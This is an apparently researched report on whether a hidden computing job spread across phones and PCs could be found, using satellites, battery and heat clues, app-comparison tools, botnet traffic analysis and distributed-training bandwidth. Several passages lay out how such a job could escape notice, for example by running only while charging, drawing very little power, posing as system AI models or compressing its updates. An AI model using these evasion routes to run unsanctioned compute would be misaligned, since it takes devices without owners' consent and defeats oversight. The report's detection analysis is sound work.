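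| SatVu's HotSats | 3.5 m | about 82,000 | When a customer orders an image | Second and third satellites returning images |

The MODIS instruments on NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites view a strip about 2,300 km wide. NASA (2026) set 1 December 2026 as the end date for science data from Terra, which will have spent 27 years in orbit. NASA's *Terra* gives September 2027 as the projected end for Aqua. Both satellites have drifted from their original orbits, which changes the time of day they take measurements. NASA recommends a newer instrument, VIIRS, as the replacement.

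Landsat's thermal data come on a 30-metre grid, but *HeatCast* (2026) lists the underlying resolution as 100 metres. Clouds also make some Landsat images unusable. *End-to-End Landsat Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction with AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2026) collected 60 daytime scenes of New York from 2022 and discarded eight because less than a tenth of the area had valid data.

SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents early images from HotSat-2, including one of a Cuban refinery taken two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports that HotSat-3 has since returned its first images.

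### How much heat does a city give off?

Anthropogenic heat flux is the heat that human activity releases per square metre of land. It includes heat from buildings, vehicles, factories and people's bodies. City-wide averages typically range from a few watts to a few tens of watts per square metre, and dense business districts can exceed 100.

Researchers can estimate a city's waste heat from energy statistics. New York City's electricity demand peaks at 11 GW, according to Epoch AI, and the city has about 780 square kilometres of land, so its electricity use releases about 14 watts of heat per square metre at the peak. A full estimate would also include heat from gas, petrol and people's bodies.

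Energy totals for a whole city may be accurate to within a few percent. Errors for one district or hour can be much larger, because researchers have to guess where people use the energy and how long buildings hold the heat. A 10% error in New York's 14 watts per square metre would be 1.4 watts. Because the estimate starts from electricity data, it can't reveal a hidden load that those data don't already show.

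The other method measures everything else that carries energy to or from the surface and treats the remainder as human heat:

F = H + E + S − R.

F is the anthropogenic heat flux and R is the net radiation the surface receives. H is the heat that warms the air, E is the heat used to evaporate water, and S is the heat that the ground and buildings store.

Suppose that on a summer afternoon H is 250 watts per square metre, E is 100, S is 150 and R is 480. The remainder is 20 watts. If each of the four measurements has an independent error of 10%, the error in the remainder is

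√(25² + 10² + 15² + 48²) = 57 watts per square metre,

almost three times the quantity being estimated. Averaging many days would not remove a baseline error from, say, a badly calibrated instrument. Anything the researchers leave out, such as heat that the wind carries in from elsewhere, also ends up in the remainder.

### The same gigawatt, concentrated and spread out

A single site can already hold a gigawatt of computing. Epoch AI lists Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts. The table covers one gigawatt of heat spread over each of three areas, assuming that a surface loses an extra 20 watts per square metre for each degree it warms.

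| Where the gigawatt is | Area | Heat per square metre | Calculated surface warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One facility | 1 km² | 1,000 W | 50 °C |
| A large city | 1,000 km² | 1 W | 0.05 °C |
| A country the size of Germany | 357,000 km² | 0.003 W | 0.0001 °C |

Fans at a real facility blow most of the heat into the air, so the ground would not become 50 °C warmer. But the equipment that releases the heat would be obvious. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air-cooled condensers at data centers discharge air 8 to 14 °C warmer than their surroundings.

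The figure of 20 watts per degree is rough. Andy Masley, who writes a blog partly about AI's environmental effects, uses 10 to 15 watts for outdoor surfaces in a light breeze and notes that it can be higher. The earlier example of a house wall used 25. For values from 10 to 25 watts, the city warms by 0.04 to 0.1 °C. Even these estimates are high, because they assume that all the heat passes through surfaces the satellite can see. In winter, some of the computers would also replace electric heating and so add no extra heat.

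Producing that gigawatt would take 3.3 million gaming PCs. If 8 million residents each had a phone running a hidden job at 3 watts, the phones would give off 24 megawatts and warm the city's surfaces by about 0.001 °C.

Satellite measurements of land temperature are often wrong by 1 °C or more, which is at least 20 times the warming from the full gigawatt. The weather can also change the true temperature by several degrees from one day to the next.

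Averaging images would help if their errors were independent. With an error of 1 °C per image, reducing the error to a third of 0.05 °C would take 3,600 images. Collecting them would take 69 years at New York's rate of 52 usable Landsat scenes a year, or ten years with a satellite that had a clear view every day. Combining more pixels from the same image doesn't help much, because an error in the estimated water vapour over a city affects most of its pixels in the same way.

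An observer could remove much of the weather's effect by subtracting the temperature of the surrounding countryside, but changes in land cover would still affect the result. Masley estimates that buildings are 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day. At the lower figure, new roofs and car parks on 2.5 square kilometres of former grassland would raise the average temperature of a 1,000-square-kilometre city by 0.05 °C, as much as the hidden gigawatt would. A growing city could easily build that much while the observer was still collecting images.

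### What satellites do see

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out, and SatVu says the heat shows which parts of the site are running. An ordinary photograph can show that a building is complete, but often can't show whether the machines inside are running.

The image presumably dates from 2023, because SatVu's only satellite until 2026 had stopped working two years before the release. SatVu nevertheless described the image as revealing "near-real-time activity". *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company hopes to do better with a larger fleet, which could revisit a site up to 20 times a day.

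A 3.5-metre pixel fits on the roof of a house, but that wouldn't help much in detecting a single computer. As with a drone, a satellite would see little difference because the thermostat keeps the house at about the same temperature whether or not the computer is running.

Epoch AI estimates the power of data centers mainly from ordinary satellite photographs rather than thermal ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts count the cooling units outside a building, measure their fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate

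computing power draw = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice and expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI tuned the model on some of the data used to check it, so errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause errors. When analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an implausible estimate of 1.5 GW.

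Finding the sites is harder than measuring them. Epoch AI learns about most of them from company announcements, news reports and databases, then uses satellite images to work out the details. For example, its analysts read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county for buildings like Amazon's. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It says many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing.

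Some large sites are also hard to spot. Amazon's standard data centers can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings without recognizable features.

Satellites can also look for air pollution. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis draws nearly a gigawatt from its own gas power plant, about 1.5 km away across the Mississippi state line. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured the plant's nitrogen oxides with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that covers the mainland United States every hour. TEMPO's pixels measure 2 by 4.5 km, far too coarse to show the building, but the plant's exhaust comes from one place.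 Home computers draw their electricity from the grid, so any extra pollution would come from power stations that also supply everyone else.

### Do data centers warm the land around them?

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, reported that satellites could detect the effect of data centers on temperature over a wide area. They used MODIS temperatures from 2004 to 2024, on a grid enhanced to 500 metres, for 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas. After removing seasonal patterns, they compared the temperature at each site with its average over the preceding years.

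One study found that the land surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average after a data center opened, with increases at individual sites ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The result hardly changed whether the baseline was the previous year or the previous ten. The study also found an average increase of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away and some warming up to 10 km away, and estimated that more than 340 million people could be affected.

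Masley argues that the satellites recorded new buildings rather than waste heat. A 500-metre pixel covers 250,000 square metres. If roofs and paving are 20 °C warmer than grass, replacing grass with them across a tenth of the pixel raises its average temperature by 2 °C, even with no servers running. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare the data centers with other new buildings, such as warehouses, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

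A data center also releases too little heat to explain the reported warming. Masley considers a 100-megawatt data center whose heat all reaches the ground within 1.6 km, an area of about 8 square kilometres. That would supply 12.5 watts per square metre, but the 1.5 °C of warming reported at that distance would require at least 15. He expects only 2% to 5% of the heat to reach the ground there, enough to warm it by a few hundredths of a degree.

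Most of the data centers were also much smaller than 100 megawatts, at around 10 to 20 megawatts according to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026). Warming all the land within 4.5 km of a data center by 1 °C would take more than 600 megawatts, even at Masley's lowest rate of heat loss.

The average temperature jumps in the month the data centers open, which remains puzzling because construction takes many months. Masley first suggested that builders add roofs and car parks at the end, but withdrew the part about roofs after hearing from people who know more about architecture. He also suspects that the opening dates are imprecise. That would explain a sudden jump only if the dates consistently marked the same late stage of construction, because random errors would blur the jump. Waste heat doesn't explain it well either, since operators usually fill a data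 center with servers gradually.

Measurements on the ground give better evidence of waste heat. Between June and October 2025, David Sailor and colleagues at Arizona State University drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers near Phoenix, with capacities from 36 to 169 megawatts. The air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than the air upwind, and up to 2.2 °C warmer in places. They could detect the difference about half a kilometre away, much less than the 10 km in the satellite study.

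Several cars measured both sides of a data center at the same time, so changes in the weather largely cancelled out. Computers scattered across a whole city would warm the air on every side, leaving no unheated air nearby for comparison.

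## Would the owners of the devices notice?

Phone owners handle their phones every day and see the battery level, so they might notice a load far too small to stand out at the electricity meter. PC owners may hear the fans or find that games run slowly.

### A phone's energy and heat budget

Manufacturers list battery capacity in milliamp-hours (mAh), which measure charge. Multiplying the charge by the battery's voltage, about 3.8 volts, gives the energy, so the Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra's 5,000 mAh battery holds about 19 watt-hours. Some newer phones hold much more. *Silicon-carbon batteries have changed the game* (Triggs, 2026) reports a test of an 8,000 mAh phone that lasted two days of typical use, and mentions a £499 phone with 10,000 mAh.

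In *Investigating Skin Temperature-Based Overheating in mmWave Smartphones*, Pu and Wu (2023) found that a Google Pixel 5 drew about 0.5 watts when awake with nothing running, 3.7 watts with the main processor fully busy, and 8.8 watts when it was also downloading at full speed over a fast form of 5G. *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that running a language model can raise a phone's power draw to 8 to 10 watts and its processor's temperature to 80 °C.

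The phone's surface stays much cooler than the processor. Pu and Wu found that, once temperatures had settled,

surface temperature = air temperature + 5 °C × power in watts.

The table combines this with battery life, using assumed 24-hour averages of 0.5 watts for a phone in normal use (the 12 watt-hours a day estimated earlier) and 0.05 watts for an unused phone.

| Extra load | Extra surface warmth | Battery life, 5,000 mAh, normal use | Battery life, 5,000 mAh, unused | Battery life, 10,000 mAh, normal use |
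|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 38 hours | 380 hours | 76 hours |
| 0.1 W | 0.5 °C | 32 hours | 127 hours | 63 hours |
| 1 W | 5 °C | 13 hours | 18 hours | 25 hours |
| 4 W | 20 °C | 4 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours |

An owner who charges the phone every night probably wouldn't notice an extra 0.1 watts, which would use 8% of the smaller battery or 4% of the larger one over 16 hours away from the charger. An extra 1 watt would run down the smaller battery before bedtime, so the owner would know within a day that something was wrong. The larger battery would still last until the nightly charge.

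Heat limits the load before the battery does. *How Much of Wireless Rate Can Smartphones Support in 5G Networks?* (2018) gives 45 °C as the highest safe surface temperature, because hotter surfaces can slowly burn the skin. By Pu and Wu's formula, a phone like theirs reaches that temperature at 4 watts in a 25 °C room and at 2 watts if the room is 35 °C. The phone slows its processor to stay below 45 °C. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), continuous AI work made a Galaxy S24 Ultra 15% slower and an iPhone 41.5% slower. Both slowdowns are smaller than the 50% assumed earlier for a hidden training job.

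Smaller devices warm up more for the same power. *Draining our Glass* (2014) reports that each watt raised the temperature of Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, by about 10 °C.

Extra load also wears out the battery. One charge cycle uses energy equal to the battery's full capacity. If a battery keeps 80% of its capacity after 800 cycles, the 5,000 mAh phone would reach that point in about three and a half years of normal use. An extra watt day and night would shorten that to 14 months.

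A job that runs only while the device is charging adds few charge cycles, but its heat ages the battery. By a common rule of thumb, the chemical reactions that age a battery double in speed for every 10 °C rise in temperature. A job drawing three watts for six hours a night would speed up this chemical ageing by roughly 45%. The owner would see the effect only months later, when it would look like ordinary wear.

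### ESEA's hidden bitcoin miner

ESEA ran an online gaming league and required players to install anti-cheat software. In April 2013, that software also began mining bitcoins on players' graphics processors. New Jersey alleged that over 14,000 computers were affected, according to GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey*.

According to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint*, the mining lasted from 12 to 30 April. The program tracked mouse movement and mined only when the owner was away, so it didn't slow down anyone's games. But one player checked his computer while it was idle. In a forum post quoted by WeLiveSecurity (2013), he wrote that his graphics processor had been over 90% busy for two days, at temperatures in the high 60s to low 70s, which was hot for that card. He investigated and found the miner.

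PC Gamer's *ESEA release malware into public client, forcing users to farm Bitcoins* reports that an ESEA co-founder first said the mining had run for 48 hours. After users replied that their antivirus programs had been flagging the software for longer, he admitted it had been mining since 14 April. ESEA blamed an employee for misusing test code. It agreed to a settlement that included a $325,000 payment, according to Help Net Security's *E-sports to pay $1M to settle covert Bitcoin mining complaint*, but denied the state's allegations.

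The mining had earned $3,713.55, or about 27 cents per computer. If each graphics processor drew an extra 150 watts and all of them mined at once, the total would have been 2.1 megawatts. On a 100-gigawatt grid, even an operator who knew the baseline to within 0.1% could be certain of detecting only loads a hundred times larger.

With owners, unlike with electricity totals, one good observation can be enough. If each of N owners independently has a probability q of finding the program and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

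1 − (1 − q)^N.

If q is one in 10,000, the chance of discovery is 75% for 14,000 computers and practically 100% for a million. For a program to have an even chance of staying secret on a million devices, q would have to be below about one in 1.4 million.

ESEA's customers were unusually likely to find a miner, since many gamers monitor their graphics cards and these customers shared a forum. A phone owner who notices that their phone is warm may just restart it. The formula also treats owners as independent, although a well-hidden program might avoid detection by all of them in the same way, for example by stopping whenever somebody opens a list of running programs.

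### Loapi's swollen battery

In 2017 the security company Kaspersky analysed Loapi, a malicious program for Android phones that posed as antivirus software or an adult app. Kaspersky's Securelist report *Jack of all trades* describes separate modules for showing advertisements, sending text messages, signing victims up to paid services, relaying web traffic and mining Monero.

The researchers installed Loapi on a test phone. After two days of constant mining and traffic, the battery had swollen enough to deform the phone's cover. In a separate 24-hour experiment, two of Loapi's modules tried to open about 28,000 web addresses on one device, or one every three seconds.

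The test used a single phone, whose battery may already have been weak. The researchers knew that the phone was infected, so the test doesn't show how quickly an ordinary owner would have found the cause. Loapi was also conspicuous because it kept showing requests for administrator rights until the user agreed.

Kaspersky thought the program's developers probably did not want to damage phones, because they earned money only while the program was running. A more carefully designed miner would limit its power draw. A job that drew 0.1 watts around the clock would use 2.4 watt-hours a day on each phone, compared with 18 for one that drew 3 watts for six hours a night. At equal efficiency, the low-power job would need 7.5 times as many phones to do the same work.

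### Comparing half a million phones

The owner of one phone can't easily tell whether an app normally uses a lot of energy or is malfunctioning on that phone. Researchers at Berkeley and the University of Helsinki addressed this with Carat, a free app released in 2012 that compared phones with one another. *Carat* (Oliner, Iyer and colleagues, 2013) describes how the app worked.

Carat occasionally recorded the battery level, the running apps, the phone model and the version of the operating system. If the battery fell from 80% to 74% in two hours, the discharge rate was 3% an hour. A server then compared the average rate while an app was running, m₁, with the average while it wasn't, m₂. It flagged the app if

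m₁ − m₂ > 1.96 × (s₁/√n₁ + s₂/√n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rates in the two groups and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. The right-hand side is the combined margin of error, which shrinks as more phones take part.

Carat called an app a "hog" if it generally drained phones faster, and a "bug" if it normally used little energy but used much more on certain phones. Hidden computing could make an app a hog if it ran in every copy, but would look like a bug if it ran in only a few.

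More than 400,000 phones supplied enough data for a diagnosis. Carat classified 10,110 of the 102,421 apps as hogs and found 233,258 cases of an app behaving as a bug on a particular phone. For example, the Kindle app drained the battery unusually fast on 254 of 2,617 Apple devices, apparently because it was synchronising over the mobile network.

Oliner and colleagues also tested Carat by adding faults to a copy of a Wikipedia app. One fault overused the processor, one the radio and one the location sensor. They ran each for a day on one iPhone, opening the app only a few times, and Carat detected all three. The team also checked by hand about 50 of the hogs and bugs Carat had found in ordinary use and saw no false alarms. But those were the highest-ranked cases, by severity and popularity, so the result is little evidence about lower-ranked ones. A hidden miner would also have been one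 entry in a list of about 10,000 hogs, most of them presumably harmless.

Comparing phones that have an app with phones that don't could detect loads too small for an owner to notice. Suppose phones draw an average of 0.5 watts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 watts, and each contributes one independent reading. About 400 phones in each group would be enough to detect an extra 0.1 watts, and about 40,000 in each would be enough to detect 0.01 watts. More phones wouldn't correct for existing differences between the groups, though. If the people who install a particular game also watch more videos, their phones will drain faster even if the game does no hidden computation.

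Carat discarded readings taken while a phone was charging and removed the operating system's own processes from its lists. It would therefore have missed a hidden job that followed BOINC's rules and ran only while the phone was charging, or one disguised as part of the system.

Later work shows that charging data can be useful. *Accurate Online Full Charge Capacity Modeling of Smartphone Batteries* (2016) used about 3 million Carat readings from charging phones to find batteries that had lost capacity. *The Company You Keep* (2013), which studied malware on phones, used a version of Carat that also recorded battery temperature. A phone that is fully charged but still warm at four in the morning would be suspicious, especially if other phones of the same model were cool.

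### What phones tell their owners now

In September 2026 Google began adding short battery summaries to Pixel 10 and newer phones. *Google is rolling out a handy new battery feature for Pixel phones* (Horne and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a phone that had used 15% of its battery. The summary described this as more than usual for that time of day and listed WhatsApp and Google as the biggest users. Unlike Carat, the summary apparently compares a phone with its own past, so the battery use of a hidden job that had been running for months would count as usual.

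The summaries may also miss a job that isn't part of a familiar app. *Pixels could soon get AI-powered 'Battery Usage Summaries'* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports, based on the code of a test version, that the feature covers only apps used in the previous 14 days and leaves out system apps. Radochia tried the finished feature in *I used Pixel’s new battery summaries for a week* (2026), and it mostly named the apps he expected.

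Even a complete list might be inaccurate. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that software estimates of a phone's power use can drift from the true value during long AI jobs, because heat keeps changing the processor's speed.

Apple's and Google's app stores ban apps that mine cryptocurrency on the phone. Security programs mainly look for known malicious code and suspicious behaviour rather than unexplained energy use. They can reveal a problem before the owner notices heat, as ESEA's customers found. But a warning helps only if somebody takes it seriously, and players who trusted ESEA could easily have dismissed theirs as a false alarm.

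### Blaming the battery, the weather or an update

A phone battery that has lost 20% of its capacity shortens the time between charges as much as drawing an extra 0.125 watts would. A room that is 5 °C warmer heats the phone's surface as much as drawing an extra watt would. An owner who noticed the effects of a small hidden load could therefore attribute them to an aging battery or a warm room, which are usually the real causes of such changes.

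Owners also often blame software updates for battery drain. *It's not just you* (Rao, 2026) reports that in October 2026, several owners of Galaxy S24 and S25 phones complained of battery drain after a Samsung update. One owner's phone had lost 95% of its charge after 3 hours and 15 minutes of screen time. If a hidden program had started running that week, the owners of affected phones would probably have blamed the update too.

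Owners may blame a software update for battery drain that has another cause. *A Galaxy S25 FE user blamed One UI for battery drain* (Mehta, 2026) describes an owner whose phone overheated and lost charge even when idle. The owner first suspected Samsung's update, then found a malfunctioning WhatsApp service. The underlying cause was a conflict between Google's background software and an unofficial substitute for it, which the owner had installed to run modified YouTube apps. Many people wouldn't persist through two wrong explanations as this owner did.

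The most obvious clue, a drained battery, disappears if the phone computes while plugged in. Triggs's 8,000 mAh phone took 80 minutes to charge fully, so a phone like it could compute for most of the night and still show 100% in the morning. Computing at three watts for six hours a night would use about 8 kWh a year, including charging losses, and add $1.60 to the annual electricity bill at 20 cents per kWh. A gaming PC drawing 300 watts for the same hours would add $131.

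Background AI gives owners another explanation for battery drain. Caswell (2026), in *Turns out AI was destroying my phone's battery*, blamed AI assistants, photo tools and other always-on features for draining her phone, and changed a setting to stop it. Some of this drain comes from running AI on the device. *EnerInfer* found that a phone polishing text with its own model used over 1.38 times as much power as when it sent the work to a data center.

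A hidden load of 0.1 watts uses as much energy in a day as about 160 requests to the 1.5-billion-parameter model described earlier. That would be unusual on a phone that never ran AI, but not on one that automatically handled several hundred requests a day. Checking storage wouldn't help the owner much either. A hidden 3-billion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would take up 1.5 gigabytes, less than 1% of the storage on a 256-gigabyte phone, and would be easy to mistake for one of the manufacturer's own models.

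An owner could switch off every AI feature and see whether the drain continued. This would distinguish a hidden job from the known features, unless the job was part of one of them and stopped too.

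## Would network traffic give it away?

A device that takes part in a hidden job has to receive work and return results, even if its owner notices nothing. The amount of traffic this creates depends on how much data the job exchanges for each unit of computation.

### Data exchanged per unit of computation

A typical PC took about two hours to process each of SETI@home's half-megabyte work units. At the project's 2020 average of about 4 gigaFLOP/s per computer (a gigaFLOP/s is 10^9 FLOP/s), that is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per unit, or roughly 16 kilobytes of data per trillion FLOP.

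When devices train an AI model together, they have to exchange changes to its parameters. The table compares SETI@home with two training jobs discussed earlier. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters, and its machines sent one byte for each and are assumed to have reached 30% of their peak 16-bit speed. The other job is training the hypothetical 200-million-parameter model on phones running at half their peak speed, with the same interval between exchanges as INTELLECT-1 and one byte per parameter.

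| Job | Data per exchange | Computation per exchange | Data per trillion FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home on a home PC | 0.5 MB | 3.1 × 10^13 FLOP | 16 kB |
| INTELLECT-1 on a server with eight H100s | 10 GB | 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP | 2 kB |
| Small model on one phone | 200 MB | 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP | 80 kB |

INTELLECT-1 needed less data per operation than SETI@home, but only because its servers were so fast. In this kind of training, a device sends an update for the whole model at every exchange, however little it has computed since the last one. Replacing one fast server with a thousand slow devices that together match its speed therefore multiplies the traffic by a thousand. A SETI@home computer downloaded a new work unit only after finishing the last, so doing the same work on slower computers didn't increase the total traffic.

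### How investigators find botnets in traffic

Machines in a botnet may exchange little data, but they run the same program, so they tend to behave alike. They often connect to the same control servers at similar times or intervals, and they look up the same domain names. Before connecting to a named server, a device requests the server's numerical address from a DNS server, which is part of the internet's address directory.

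*BotMiner*, a 2008 paper by Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, described a system that looked for such similarities without needing information about a particular botnet. For each connection leaving a network, the system recorded the time, the two addresses and the amount of data, but not the content. It summarised each machine's daily contact with each server in 52 numbers, such as how often the machine connected and how much data it sent, and grouped machines with similar numbers.

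Separately, BotMiner grouped machines that did the same suspicious things, such as sending spam or probing other computers for weaknesses. It flagged a machine that was in one of these groups and also in a group of machines with similar traffic, or that was in groups for two different suspicious activities.

The researchers recorded ten days of traffic on a campus network at Georgia Tech and mixed recordings of eight botnets into one day's traffic. BotMiner detected all eight, flagging every infected machine in six of them, 258 of 259 in another and three of four in the last. On the ordinary traffic, it wrongly flagged between zero and nine machines a day out of roughly 640 to 880, or at most 1%.

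The detection rates are weaker evidence than they look. Five of the botnets had only four machines each, all in a laboratory, and for the other three the researchers assumed that BotMiner would have detected the suspicious activity. The false alarm rate averaged about 0.5%, which would mean 150,000 false alarms a day among 30 million devices.

BotMiner would also be much less useful against a program that only computes. Without spam or attacks to detect, it could only group machines by similar connections, and it found between 1,673 and 4,958 such groups a day on one campus. Game updaters and BOINC clients also make many machines contact the same servers in the same way.

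### Aisuru and Kimwolf

In autumn 2025, domain names used to control botnets were among the most requested on the internet. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Aisuru, a botnet of hundreds of thousands of hacked routers, security cameras and other devices, switched from Google's DNS servers to Cloudflare's in early October. Cloudflare publishes a ranking of popular domains, and within weeks Aisuru's domains repeatedly outranked those of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

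Cloudflare's ranking counted lookups rather than devices, so it didn't show that Aisuru had more devices than Google had users. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the attacker was generating a huge number of requests, partly to attack the DNS service itself. A program that only needed to collect its next piece of work would have no reason to generate so many.

One of the top domains apparently belonged to Kimwolf, a related botnet that mainly infects Android TV boxes. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security research group XLab, reports that the domain ranked second on 24 October and first a week later. XLab believes the same people run both botnets.

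XLab then took over one of Kimwolf's control domains, so infected devices connected to XLab's server and revealed their internet addresses. The security company Synthient published its own count in *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| XLab | Addresses on 3 December 2025 | 1.36 million |
| XLab | Addresses on 4 December | 1.83 million |
| XLab | Different addresses from 3 to 5 December | 2.7 million |
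| XLab | Different addresses in total | 3.66 million |
| Synthient | Different addresses in a week | about 12 million |
| Synthient | Estimated devices | about 2 million |

The counts differ so much because addresses don't match devices one to one. Internet providers often give homes new addresses, so one TV box can appear under several. Synthient's figures imply about six addresses per device each week. All the devices in a home usually share one address, which has the opposite effect on the count.

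XLab controlled only some of Kimwolf's domains, and many TV boxes are switched off at any given time. XLab's highest daily count came when somebody else shut down other control domains, which sent more devices to the ones XLab controlled. From this, XLab estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. After Kimwolf's operators changed their domains, XLab saw only about 200,000 addresses a day, although most of the devices were presumably still infected.

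DNS records can also mislead because a lookup doesn't always mean an infection. *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise*, by the security company Infoblox, reports that nearly a quarter of the company's cloud customers had looked up a Kimwolf domain since October 2025. Most of them probably had no infected device. The lookups happened because Kimwolf's operators were searching for vulnerable devices through residential proxies, services that relay other people's traffic through phones and computers. Infoblox had misinterpreted some of these lookups earlier, and worked out the cause only after Synthient's founder gave it an exact time to compare with its logs.

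Such relaying is common. Sundvall and Brunsdon, also writing for Infoblox, found that over 65% of its cloud customers had looked up domains connected with residential proxies in 2026. An investigator looking for hidden computation would therefore find many devices already relaying data for strangers.

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* puts their combined size at over three million devices. Investigators seized domains and servers, which can cut operators off from infected devices without anyone visiting the owners' homes.

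Kimwolf is easier to detect on a network than a quiet computing job would be, because it relays traffic and takes part in attacks of about 30 terabits per second. Even so, XLab's investigation began with a copy of the program from a partner. XLab needed the control domains in that copy before it could count infected devices.

### How separate devices train one model

In ordinary training on many chips, each chip processes different data, and the chips average their corrections after every step. For DeepSeek-V3, each exchange of corrections would take about eight days over a home connection, which is why Epoch AI estimated that the whole training would take 5,000 years.

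DiLoCo, a 2023 method, makes exchanges much rarer. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model, trains it alone for perhaps 100 steps, and then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The participants average these changes, apply the result to the starting copy, and begin the next round from the updated model.

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and three participants move it to 0.47, 0.49 and 0.45. The average change is −0.03, so simple averaging would give 0.47. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that this greatly improves the model. Epoch AI reports that participants in the original experiments could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

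INTELLECT-1's participants trained for 100 steps between exchanges. Each cycle took 45 minutes, which allowed 32 exchanges a day. At 10 gigabytes per exchange, each participant sent about 320 gigabytes a day.

Uploading 320 gigabytes a day averages 30 megabits per second, half the typical home upload speed of 60. Ten people on video calls day and night would upload about as much, at 3 megabits per second each. An internet provider could easily pick out such a home from its total upload, without examining the content.

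Compression can reduce the volume a lot. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model whose participants sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. They saved the rest and added them to later updates. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the average was

64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 = 0.22 bits per parameter,

compared with 32 bits for an uncompressed change. That is a 146-fold reduction. The table applies each method to a model the size of INTELLECT-1, with 3,200 training steps a day.

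| Method | Sent per exchange | Sent per participant per day |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per parameter, after every step | 40 GB | 128,000 GB |
| 32 bits per parameter, every 100 steps | 40 GB | 1,280 GB |
| 8 bits per parameter, every 100 steps (INTELLECT-1) | 10 GB | 320 GB |
| Covenant-72B's compression, every 100 steps | 0.27 GB | 9 GB |

Nine gigabytes is about six and a half hours of video calls, which is high for one home but not extraordinary. The last row is hypothetical, though, and covers only uploads. Covenant-72B's participants also downloaded one another's updates. With 20 participants and a new round about every 21 minutes, each would upload about 130 gigabytes a day and download about 2,500.

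Those volumes are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds that Lidin and colleagues report for each exchange. An update for the full model is about 2 gigabytes, and sending it at their stated limit of 110 megabits per second would take over two minutes. Perhaps the limit applied separately to each of a participant's eight processors.

If a server combined the updates, participants would not have to download every one, but some of the compression would be lost. Different participants send changes to different parameters, so the combined update from a thousand participants could include nearly every parameter.

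### How large are these training runs?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than was used to train the largest AI models. The computation used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in five to five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted this would happen, because the organisers would have to find enough hardware. Based on the sizes of Folding@home and the Bitcoin network, it estimated that the networks used for training could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

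Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens of text. By a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1's. But Epoch AI had already estimated that the largest earlier runs used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant-72B doesn't show that the 20-fold annual growth continued.

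The speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B is also unclear. Epoch AI gives it as 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, while the batch sizes and round times in Lidin and colleagues' paper imply an average of about 7 × 10^16. At the lower speed, training would have taken about 80 days.

Neither run used ordinary household devices. INTELLECT-1 had at most 14 participants, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone could join Covenant-72B without approval, but participants were expected to have at least eight B200s, which are newer and faster. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round. Eight chips at roughly a kilowatt each would use more electricity than two cryptocurrency mining machines, so a utility could detect their power use in a home.

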